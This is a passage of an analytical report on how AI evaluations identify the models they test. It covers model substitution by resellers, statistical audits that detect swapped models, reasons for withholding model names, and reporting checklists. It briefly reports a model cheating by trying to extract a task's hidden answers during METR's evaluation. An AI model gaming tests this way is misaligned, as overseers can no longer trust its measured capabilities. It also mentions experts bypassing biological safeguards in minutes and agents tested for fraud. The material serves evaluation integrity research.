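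This test is looser than Ko's in accepting an access date alone, but stricter in requiring the detail to appear in the title or abstract. Only 50.0% of randomised trials passed, compared with 83.4% of studies that PubMed classes as comparisons or evaluations. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that half of the randomised evidence "cannot be attributed to a determinate model version", but they would need to read the methods sections to know this, since a trial would normally give its version there. The 50.0% rate is also based on just 58 trials, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 37% to 63%.

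Their main finding is that medical research is falling further behind model releases. For each paper, they identify the newest model family it names and measure the time from that family's latest release to the paper's publication. This lag averaged 1.33 quarters in early 2023 and 6.08 quarters, about a year and a half, by mid-2026.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues count "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, a family they list as discontinued, with its last release in the first quarter of 2023. A paper from the second quarter of 2026 that names only "ChatGPT" therefore gets a lag of 13 quarters, even if the model tested came out that spring. As printed, their text pattern for GPT-4 matches only if "GPT" begins a word, so it would miss "ChatGPT-4", and a paper that uses that name would count as a test of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT appear in 2,070 records, compared with 5,775 for which the researchers could calculate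 a lag.

The same problem affects their explanation of why trials look so dated. They report that 62.1% of randomised trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 15.6% of preprints, and infer that researchers who run trials choose older models. Some surely do, but a trial that used GPT-4o through the app and was described as testing "ChatGPT" in the abstract would also be counted in the discontinued group. It would fail the version test too, so trials may look both out of date and vague partly for the same reason. Separating the two problems would require reading the 58 trials in full, which would take a few days.

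For most other names, such as "GPT-4", Bin Tareaf and colleagues generously assume that a study used the latest release under that name when the paper came out. If they assume the earliest release instead, the lag grows about twice as fast, by 0.67 quarters per quarter rather than 0.33. Some entries in their hand-made release table, however, overstate the lag. For instance, the table lists Kimi as discontinued since 2023, although Kimi K3 was the comparison model in the Beam experiment of 2026. They call this table the part of the study most open to challenge and publish it in full so that others can correct it.

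### Do these audits cover safety evaluations?

None of these audits covers safety evaluations as a group. Gringras and Salahshoor cover medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. They exclude reports that are neither peer-reviewed nor on one of three preprint servers, papers that test only unreleased models, and papers that name no model. These rules would exclude RAND's 2024 study, because RAND published it as its own report and named neither model. They would exclude AISI's post about five colour-coded models for the same reasons. They would normally exclude developers' system cards too, since companies publish them on their own websites.

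Bin Tareaf and colleagues have a category for governance, regulation and safety evaluation, but it contains only PubMed-indexed papers, and they don't publish a separate disclosure rate for it. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) is closer in subject, but Gringras and Salahshoor describe it as an audit of whether the evidence supports AI safety claims, which is a different question from whether readers can identify the tested models.

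These audits therefore don't show how often safety evaluations leave models unnamed, and the RAND and AISI cases are only examples. The academic figures are a poor substitute because safety evaluators often work with developers and know exactly which checkpoint they have, so any omission is usually deliberate, whereas a doctor who writes "ChatGPT" may not know there was more to report. An audit of safety evaluations would have to collect reports directly from institutes and companies, count anonymised models instead of excluding them, and record whether the evaluator gave a reason for the omission.

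## How can anyone check that the named model is the one that answered?

An evaluator can request one model, report its name in good faith and still be wrong, because a different model answered. The audits of published papers could not detect this, because they treated each stated name as correct. Model substitution can be deliberate or accidental and can affect every question or only a few.

### How a different model comes to answer

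OpenAI does not offer direct access to its API in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices can be too high for individual researchers, so many turn to resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services "shadow APIs" and found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. To use a reseller, a researcher changes the address the script sends its questions to but leaves the official model name in place, and that name then goes into the paper.

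Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of the resellers with a fingerprint test, which compares patterns in the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the resellers. They caution that the cause of a lower score can't be determined from the score itself, and that even a fingerprint match doesn't prove which model answered. It is odd that three separate services scored almost the same, and a shared technical fault might explain that as well as a cheap substitute would. In either case, a paper that reported 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash would greatly understate the model's accuracy.

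Established hosting companies may also serve something other than the original model, for example by compressing its weights to lower precision to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions load balancing as another cause, where a host may send some questions to a different version when the requested one is busy.

Some products switch between models by design. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, "GPT-5" in ChatGPT consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router, software that chose which of the two answered each message. Smaller versions took over when users reached their usage limits. Someone who typed 100 questions into ChatGPT could truthfully report testing GPT-5, but the answers may have come from several models in unknown proportions. API users could avoid the router by choosing a model themselves.

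Safeguards can also cause another model to answer, as they did in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1. In September 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis listed one entry as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". Readers can tell from this label that another model may have answered some questions. To interpret the score, they would also need to know which model it was and how many answers it supplied.

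### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A developer can also submit one version of a model for testing and release another. LMArena runs a leaderboard on which visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and an entry under that name ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that the entry was a version optimised for conversation, and that AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the leaderboard.

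Meta had acknowledged using an "experimental chat version", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. LMArena's Style Control option corrects for features such as the length and formatting of answers. With it on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth place. The version Meta actually released came 32nd when it appeared in the update of 12 April. Style Control therefore removed only a small part of the difference, and a reader who relied on it would still have greatly overrated the released model.

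The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced LMArena's response on his blog. LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review, promised to add the released version, and changed its policies for model providers. It said Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to appeal to human voters. The identifier included the word "Experimental", but readers couldn't learn from it how the model differed from the one they could download.

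### Why a score may not reveal the substitution

If a fraction *f* of the calls goes to a substitute, the expected score is

(1 − f) × score of the named model + f × score of the substitute

Suppose the named model scores 80%, the substitute scores 40%, and 10% of calls go to the substitute. The expected score is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. On 100 questions, the standard error of an 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so 76% is one standard error below 80%. The named model alone would score 76% or less in about one run out of five.

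An evaluator who knew that the genuine model scores exactly 80% would need about 650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If only 5% of calls went to the substitute, the gap would shrink to 2 points and the evaluator would need about 2,500 questions.

Complete substitution by a much weaker model is far easier to notice. The fall on MedQA from 84% to 37% is about ten standard errors on a sample of 100 questions, so researchers who had compared even that small a sample with the official score would have known something was wrong.

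Compressing a model may barely change its score. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a compressed version scored 77.8%. An evaluator who only needs the MMLU score loses very little by not detecting the compression. But the same kind of compression lowered the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 20.4% to 15.2%, so evaluators can't assume compression is always harmless.

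### Comparing a suspect service with a reference copy

The wording of the answers contains much more information than the score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical audit that uses this wording. The auditor needs a reference copy of the model, such as downloaded weights running on the auditor's own computer. For a closed model, the reference has to be the developer's API. The audit has five steps.

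1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments, the model had to continue 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the reference copy and another ten from the suspect service, with the same temperature and maximum length.
3. Take every pair of answers to the same prompt and measure their similarity *k*, which is the share of positions at which both answers have the same character.
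4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two sources:

   MMD = average k within the reference answers + average k within the suspect answers − 2 × average k between the two groups

5. Check whether chance could explain the MMD by shuffling the answers between the groups many times, as in Chauvin and colleagues' test. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, flag the service.

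For example, suppose two answers from the reference match at 20% of positions on average, two answers from the suspect match at 23%, and an answer from the reference and one from the suspect match at 20%. The MMD is 0.20 + 0.23 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.03. If the same model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. The auditor doesn't need to know whether any answer is correct, so the test also works for tasks such as summarization and conversation.

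Gao and colleagues first tried the test on known changes. They measured its power, which is the probability that it flags a service that differs. Median power was 77.4% against versions that they had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-written). When they replaced one model entirely with another, the test always detected the change, except within the Llama family. It detected 75% of swaps between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, for instance.

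They then audited 31 endpoints at nine hosting companies that sold access to four Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Running a model at 16-bit precision is common, so they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the original, about the same as the distance between the original and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could change the answers.

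Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

A failed audit shows that the answers differ, but not why, or whether they are worse. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between endpoints.

Cai and colleagues repeated the test in April 2025 with less success. Its power to detect 8-bit compression of smaller models stayed below 20%. When they mixed answers from a larger model and its compressed version, with 20% coming from the compressed version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag a service that used only the original. Gao and colleagues had reported strong results against 8-bit compression, so the test's power seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

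*DiFR* (2025) describes a different approach that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect model. Zhu and colleagues (2025) generate about 100 answers with a local copy of the named model and use the copy's probabilities to rank the suspect model's answer among them. If both are the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

### How well do newer audits work?

Honest hosts differ in temperature, system prompts and other settings. A good audit has to tolerate these differences, but a strict test of equality doesn't. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran Gao's test on honest endpoints under six combinations of such settings, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) raised the test's threshold to allow for honest variation, and the test then had no power to detect 10% substitution. Both teams adapted the test and were promoting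 their own methods, but their results are consistent with each other.

Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often repeats the same answer to such a question, right or wrong, while other models answer differently. The auditor keeps the questions that the genuine model answers consistently and checks how often the service being tested gives a different answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the auditors kept 224 questions, and the genuine model contradicted its earlier answer on 1.3% of them. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%, so the audit flags a service only if it disagrees on roughly 16 questions (7%) or more.

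*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) checks a model's identity by asking it for random numbers. Language models are bad at producing them, and each model has its own biases, such as overusing certain digits. The method, IRIS, trains software to recognise these biases and then counts the answers that are not typical of the claimed model.

API-TAIL uses ordinary prompts and measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Each answer gets a score:

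z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

The audit first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, which corrects for much of the effect of a host's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest host would plausibly produce under any of 16 to 19 common configurations. The calculation requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT or Claude.

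| Audit | Size of one audit | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | 155 of 155 complete substitutions | 0 of 16 honest trials |
| IRIS | 80 requests | 30% substitution: average power 85% on 218 of 272 pairs of models | 1.7% |
| API-TAIL | 200 requests | 10% substitution: power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints |

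Complete substitution is now fairly easy to detect under test conditions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) used another method, with 250 requests per audit, to test all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models. Even the most similar pair was clearly distinguishable from honest service. Fang and colleagues have since added 28 honest trials with newer models, bringing the total to 44 without a false alarm. The true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 7%.

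Partial substitution is much harder to detect. For KBF to catch it 95% of the time, a cheap substitute must answer between 15% and 34% of requests, or a substitute of similar quality between 22% and 55%. KBF would often miss the 10% substitution in the worked example.

The 85% for IRIS leaves out 54 pairs of models that were hard to tell apart, many of them closely related. If IRIS missed all of these, its average over the 272 pairs would be 68%. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that the number of requests this version of the audit needs grows with the inverse square of the substituted share. By that rule, detecting a 10% share instead of 30% would take nine times as many requests, about 720. The false-alarm rate is in dispute, because Fang and colleagues ran IRIS on 16 endpoints that served the model they named, and it flagged four.

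API-TAIL has the best results at 10% substitution, but it failed when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by the developer. With the default settings and longer answers that an ordinary user would get, the audit's power was zero at 10% substitution and only 7% at 25%. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help at 10%. When another company served the same old model, the power at 10% was 69%, so the host's settings probably matter a lot. The failure is more serious than one on an unusual model would be, because an older release is a very plausible substitute.

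A test can correctly flag a difference between hosts even when neither has swapped the model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared hosts that offered the same open-weight model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, which they attribute to differences in compression and low-level software. An evaluator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a swap.

The field results for KBF need the same caution. KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and six were advertised as Claude models. On seven platforms that sell Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, KBF flagged it on five at the low price and on one at the higher price. This pattern would fit resellers saving money by using cheaper models, but cheaper ways of running the genuine model might also produce it.

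A determined host can also deceive audits of this kind, so passing one is not proof of identity.

Stronger checks require the provider's help. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor endpoints. Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest signal available through software, but many providers don't return them. Cai and colleagues also tested a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. It reduced the text the system produced per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The host would still have to agree to install it, and users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

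### What an ordinary evaluator can do

Most evaluators don't have the time or need to build an audit. The simplest precaution is to use the developer's own API, which removes the reseller and the hosting company from the chain. Fallback can still occur, and the developer can still point an alias to a new snapshot. Evaluators who can only use a reseller should report that, because readers will otherwise assume official access. Zhang and colleagues also recommend this disclosure, though they don't regard using a reseller as misconduct in itself.

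An API reply normally includes a model identifier. Evaluators can save it with each answer, along with the time and any request number. This takes little effort and can reveal changes that nobody is trying to hide, such as an alias that moved to a new snapshot halfway through the test or, if the provider reports it, a fallback to another model. A request number may also help the developer look up a disputed call. The identifier is weak evidence when it comes from a reseller, because the reseller can fill in whatever name the customer requested.

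API-TAIL works on ordinary text and needs only one answer per prompt, so for an open-weight model, an auditor could in principle run it on saved answers years after the test. A table of scores isn't enough for this check, so the evaluator should save the complete prompts and answers, including any answers that the grading script rejected.

A small set of fixed prompts can show whether the service changed during the test. The evaluator could send 25 prompts ten times each before the main test and again afterwards, then compare the two batches of answers with Gao and colleagues' method. If the batches differ, the main results may mix two systems. A substitute model that answered throughout would produce matching batches, so an evaluator who uses a reseller or a hosting company should also compare one batch with answers from the developer's API or from downloaded weights. Repeating some of the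 prompts during the main test would help catch a change that lasted only a few hours.

Asking a model for its name is a poor way to check its identity. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who developed you?" to four open models, and the answers gave at most the family and the developer. Direct questions about size or compression got correct answers less than 5% of the time, and the responses were often refusals or invented numbers. Giving the model a different name in the system prompt also made its answers much less reliable. An unexpected name is a good reason to look further, but an expected name can't distinguish a large model from a small one in the same family, or an original from a compressed copy.

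## When is an evaluator justified in withholding the name?

Some evaluators know which model they tested but choose not to publish its name. They might fear that the name would help someone misuse the model, or have promised confidentiality in return for access. They might also want to keep readers from treating a research finding as a product ranking, or to avoid pressure from developers. Evaluators have given versions of the first three reasons, though often to defend discretion in general. The fourth is largely an inference from how they describe their work.

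### Could the name guide misuse?

Ackerman and colleagues made this argument when they withheld the name of an open-source model that refused very few prompts about bacterial threats. The argument holds only if people with bad intentions don't already know which model would help them most, if the name would save them real effort, and if the harm from naming the model outweighs what everyone else would gain from knowing.

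The best support for withholding names comes from AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading system and more than 7 hours to get past those of another, released six months later. AISI named neither system. An attacker who knew which was which could avoid wasting time on the better-protected one.

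However, naming the model saves people only the effort of finding it. If five leading products are open to the public, anyone can send all five the same request and see which ones refuse. Judging whether an answer is correct is much harder for a novice, so a named result graded by experts could reveal more than a named refusal rate. But named results of that kind are already public. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on a test of virology lab troubleshooting, where expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. One more named score would add little to what a novice can already look up.

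AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into open-weight models. Naming an open-weight model with a low refusal rate would therefore mainly help people who lack the skill to remove refusals themselves, though they are still a concern.

How long naming a model remains dangerous depends on who runs it. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the weakness, the name no longer helps anyone exploit it. AISI warns that when anyone can download the weights, the developer can't patch the copies. The argument for withholding the name therefore holds longest for open models, but companies that build products on them also need the warning for longer.

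Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies, doubt that information hazards are "the full story" behind missing details. Companies also left out facts that would hardly help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores on a test. Ho and Berg were writing about companies' reports on their own models, but evaluators could likewise ask what an attacker could do with a model's name that he couldn't do without it.

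### Does access depend on confidentiality?

Outside evaluators often test a model before its release or with its safeguards removed, and both require the developer's cooperation. If developers cooperate only when they control what becomes public, an evaluator who insists on naming every model may get less access to models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with testers, who must submit their publications for written approval. The excerpts treat "Non-Public Models" and their outputs as confidential, which include any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts research results obtained from the generally available version of OpenAI's technology.

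These terms give a tester a good reason not to name an unreleased model. That reason mostly goes away once the model is released, although a checkpoint that OpenAI never releases could stay confidential for longer.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how UK AISI, a government evaluator, uses one set of code names for the main AI companies and another for pre-deployment tests. Staff use them in messages about testing to keep commercially sensitive information within the team. This protects unannounced launches, but it doesn't explain why a published report on public models would need code names.

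There is a fair amount of evidence that evaluators can name the models they test and still get access, and public evidence of an evaluator losing access for naming a model is hard to find. METR's list of evaluations has at least 12 entries marked "Partnership" between March 2023 and September 2026, and all of them name the models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) names Opus 4.5 Preview and GPT-5, and the institute could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models it tested.

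A developer may approve the release of even an unflattering result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version METR calls "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. METR detected more cheating, such as attempts to extract a task's hidden answers, than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The cheating made the main result almost unusable. That result estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI approved the post, which included all of these details.

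Confidentiality can also cover details other than the name. After OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. He also confirmed that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would have been good to specify this, so the report's vagueness about the variant seems to have been an oversight.

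These examples come from evaluations that companies agreed to, and a company that expects a bad result may not agree. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust oversight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report. They could, however, redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and until they approved the use of that information they could leave the project unannounced. These cases therefore support naming models when developers keep some control over what else appears. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if an evaluator named a model in an alarming report against the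 developer's wishes.

### Do codes prevent misleading rankings?

A study designed to improve testing methods may use too few tasks to rank models fairly, but naming the models in a table encourages readers to rank them anyway. RAND's researchers similarly withheld names, saying that single examples could mislead readers about a particular model. AISI writes in its Trends Report that it does not aim to "compare specific models or developers". METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its risk report.

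A joint exercise by nine members of an international network of government evaluators is a good test of this argument. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to July 2025. One part tested, in nine languages, whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Models A and B were the agents. Models C and D judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators checked the judgments.

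Seah and colleagues write that test results and model capabilities were "not the primary focus", because they wanted to learn how to test agents. This is probably why they used codes instead of names. They describe A and C as large models with closed weights and B and D as smaller models with open weights, and they report what each developer says about language support. Model D's developer claims support only for English, so a reader who sees D misjudge an answer in Telugu has an obvious possible explanation without knowing D's name.

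The codes also make it hard to check for one possible source of grading bias. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more generously. Model C, which judged Model A, might come from the same family, but the descriptions don't give enough detail to tell. The human annotations can show that C was too lenient towards A, but not whether a shared family was the cause. Seah and colleagues could have kept all four names secret and still stated which models came from the same developer.

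The exercise also examined how safe the models themselves were as agents, and people who use Model A have an interest in the answer. AISI's Trends Report raises the same conflict when it describes some recent systems as vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks. AISI may not have wanted to compare products, but a hospital or bank choosing one would want that comparison.

Naming models encourages careless rankings, as the coverage of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score showed. An evaluator can reduce the problem by putting the names in an appendix, printing the margin of error beside each score and stating which differences are too small to interpret. Some journalists will ignore these precautions, but if a named model is public, other people can retest it and correct a bad ranking. Nobody can do the same for a reader who wrongly guesses which model "Model A" is.

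### Would names bring pressure or narrow fixes?

A developer might threaten to sue over a damaging result, or quietly stop working with the evaluator. It might also train its next model to pass the published test without making it safer in general. The closest support for the worry about retaliation is METR's remark that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. METR says this affected the design of its risk report and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR does not present this as an argument for anonymity or mention legal threats.

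Hiding the name from the public relieves only part of any such pressure, because a developer that supplied the model already knows which one the evaluator tested and can object before publication. Evaluators have more freedom with models that anyone can download. METR's list includes three entries on DeepSeek and Qwen models marked "No company involvement", and all three include the models' names.

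Anonymity is an even weaker defence against narrow fixes. In 2024, UK AISI's private findings gave developers what they needed for a narrow fix, even though the public did not know the models' names. Keeping the test questions secret is a better defence. UK AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and an evaluator can also write new questions for the next round.

### What does secrecy cost?

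When an evaluator withholds a model's name, readers lose outside checks and comparisons. Ho and Berg explain why this loss matters especially when the evaluator is independent. Companies have an incentive to test or report too little, and they rarely run one another's private tests, so a third party that tests several companies' models could fill a large gap if it named them.

Withholding names also shields the developer of a weak model from public questions and spreads suspicion to the developers of better ones. If one of five unnamed models does badly, customers of all five have reason to worry. Unless its agreement forbids this, a developer whose model did well could announce which code referred to its model. Readers would then start guessing about the rest, so anonymity can break down in a way the evaluator doesn't control.

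### Ways to withhold less

An evaluator with a good reason for secrecy doesn't have to choose between publishing the name now and never publishing it.

| Route | What it protects | What readers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed naming | An unreleased product or an unfixed weakness | The full identity, later |
| Attestation by a third party | The name, for as long as necessary | An outside check on the evaluator's account |
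| Code with release date and tier | The exact identity, if several models fit | Rough comparisons now |
| Sealed record | The exact identity | Later proof that nobody changed the name |

Delayed naming suits confidentiality terms that expire, but a long delay makes the name less useful. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete would grow about 34-fold in two years. A name published that late still helps people study the trend, but is of little use to someone choosing a model. The evaluator should state in the original report what date or event will end the delay, because otherwise nobody can hold the evaluator to it.

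McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for sensitive details in developers' reports. The developer leaves the detail out, gives it to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that party. Their examples of hazardous information concern weapons, not model names, but they allow attestation whenever an evaluator reasonably believes that publishing a detail would be against the public interest. For an unnamed model, a useful statement would confirm that the independent party has the exact identifier on file, that the published description is accurate, and that the developer has received the findings. Readers would still have to trust the independent party. If that party ran the test, a different body should make the statement.

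An evaluator who publishes a code, release date and tier in place of a model's name can make the code more useful by keeping it the same in every publication, so that readers can combine the results. Each new result is also a clue to the name, so this works best when many similar models exist.

The sealed record is an illustration borrowed from cryptography. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The evaluator writes down the exact model identifier, the settings and the test dates, adds a long random string *r*, and publishes

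c = SHA-256(record + r)

The value *c* appears in the original report. When the reason for secrecy ends, the evaluator publishes the record and *r*, and anyone can recalculate the hash. If it matches *c*, the evaluator has not changed the name since the original report.

The random string is necessary because there are so few candidate models. If the evaluator hashed only the identifier, a reader could hash the names of all 264 models in Epoch AI's index in well under a second and see which one matched. If the evaluator adds 256 random bits, the reader would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ strings (about 10⁷⁷) for each name, which is more than any computer can try. Each model needs its own random string. If Models A and B shared one, opening A's record would reveal the string, and readers could then identify B by trying the names again.

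A seal can't show that the evaluator recorded the right model, and it can't force anyone to open it. If the evaluator loses *r*, no one can ever open the record. Leaving a copy of the record and *r* with the institute that provides the attestation would solve the last problem and help with the other two.

### When, and for how long?

Withholding a model's name is easiest to defend when the evaluator can identify a specific harm that naming it would cause, explain why omitting less would not prevent that harm, and say when the withholding will end. How long to wait then depends on the reason for withholding the name.

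- **The model is unreleased.** The evaluator can wait until release. If the developer abandons the model, the two-year limit in OpenAI's excerpt is a reasonable maximum, with an exception for real trade secrets.
- **A hosted model has a serious weakness.** The evaluator can wait until the developer fixes it, with a deadline in case the developer does nothing. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days, which could serve as a starting point.
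- **An open-weight model gives unusually dangerous help.** No fix can reach every copy, so the evaluator should review the decision at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, and publish once the name would no longer give an attacker a meaningful advantage. Until then, an independent institute should hold the name.
- **The study is about methods.** If the models are public, the evaluator should normally name them and explain why the results don't support a ranking.
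- **The evaluator fears retaliation.** It should deposit the name with an independent body and, if it safely can, disclose that outside pressure affected the report.

By these standards, AISI could justify at most a short delay in naming its five models in May 2024, since they were already public. RAND had a fair reason to keep individual quotations anonymous, but that reason doesn't justify still withholding the names of two models from summer 2023 more than three years later. Ackerman and colleagues have the strongest case, because their model was open and answered almost everything. But they set no date for reconsidering whether to name it, and an open model that stood out in 2025 may be unremarkable by now.

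## What should evaluators report, and who could require it?

An evaluator who has no reason to keep a model's identity secret still has to decide how much detail to report about it. Reporting too little can cause problems years later. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objects to a review of mental health studies that pooled results for "GPT-4", because OpenAI offered several snapshots with different behaviour under that name during the period the review covered. Reviewers can separate results by snapshot only if the original papers reported which snapshot they tested.

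### What existing standards ask for

Checklists for medical AI existed before ChatGPT, but *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that they don't fully fit language models, which can answer the same input differently each time. Several groups have since written new ones.

McCaslin and colleagues published their standard, STREAM, in August 2025. Its 28 criteria apply to developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Gringras and Salahshoor added a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI v1.2, to their 2026 audit. They argue that existing medical guidelines cover trials, prediction models and diagnostic tools, but not the most common kind of capability study, in which researchers try an off-the-shelf model on an applied task.

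Medical researchers can also use MI-CLEAR-LLM, a deliberately short list for studies of a model's accuracy. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* to cover chatbots, APIs and models that researchers run themselves. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is much longer, with 14 main items and 32 subitems that apply to every study, and more for particular designs. *Guidelines for empirical studies in software engineering involving large language models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) tells researchers to report settings even when they kept the defaults, because a provider can change a default later.

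*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects results others have already published, puts them in a common format and flags what is missing. Authors don't have to fill in a new form.

The table shows each standard's criteria for reporting model identity. For Evaluation Cards, it shows what the software checks to determine whether a result is reproducible.

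| Standard | Exact version | Test date | Access route | Settings | Safeguards | Relation to the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VERSIO-AI v1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | Partly | No | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Baltes and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
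| Evaluation Cards | Matched to a standard name | Not checked | Not checked | Yes | Not checked | Not checked |

None of the six covers every column. The gaps in STREAM and VERSIO-AI reflect their intended users. A developer testing its own model doesn't need a reseller or a public API, so McCaslin and colleagues had little reason to ask about the route. An academic testing a public product is usually testing the released model, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't ask how it relates to other versions. But an outside institute that tests an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities needs both lists, because it has to describe the safeguards and the checkpoint as well as the date and the route.

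TRIPOD-LLM asks for the last date of training, which can't replace the test date, because two snapshots may share a training cutoff.

Name matching in Evaluation Cards helps readers gather all the results for one model, but it can't recover details that the original reports left out. Reuel and colleagues give "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as an example of inconsistent names for the same model. Results reported only as "GPT-4" may come from the March 2023 snapshot, so merging all three names could mix them with results from gpt-4-0613, which gave very different answers in some tests. It would be safer to file results with the less specific names under the GPT-4 family and reserve the gpt-4-0613 entry for results that name that snapshot.

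The developer of a closed product may not reveal its exact version. In that case, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises researchers to report the developer's own version name, the exact range of dates, and any changes the developer announced during the study. It also advises them to keep the full conversations where possible, and to report it as a limitation if the developer doesn't promise to keep the version stable. REFINE, another checklist for medical research, asks for the model's name, developer, version or API identifier, training cutoff, and release date, or the date of access if there is no release date.

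### How STREAM connects the tested version to the released one

McCaslin and colleagues award half a point for meeting each criterion's minimum requirement and one point for meeting its fuller requirement. Criterion 3(i) covers the model version.

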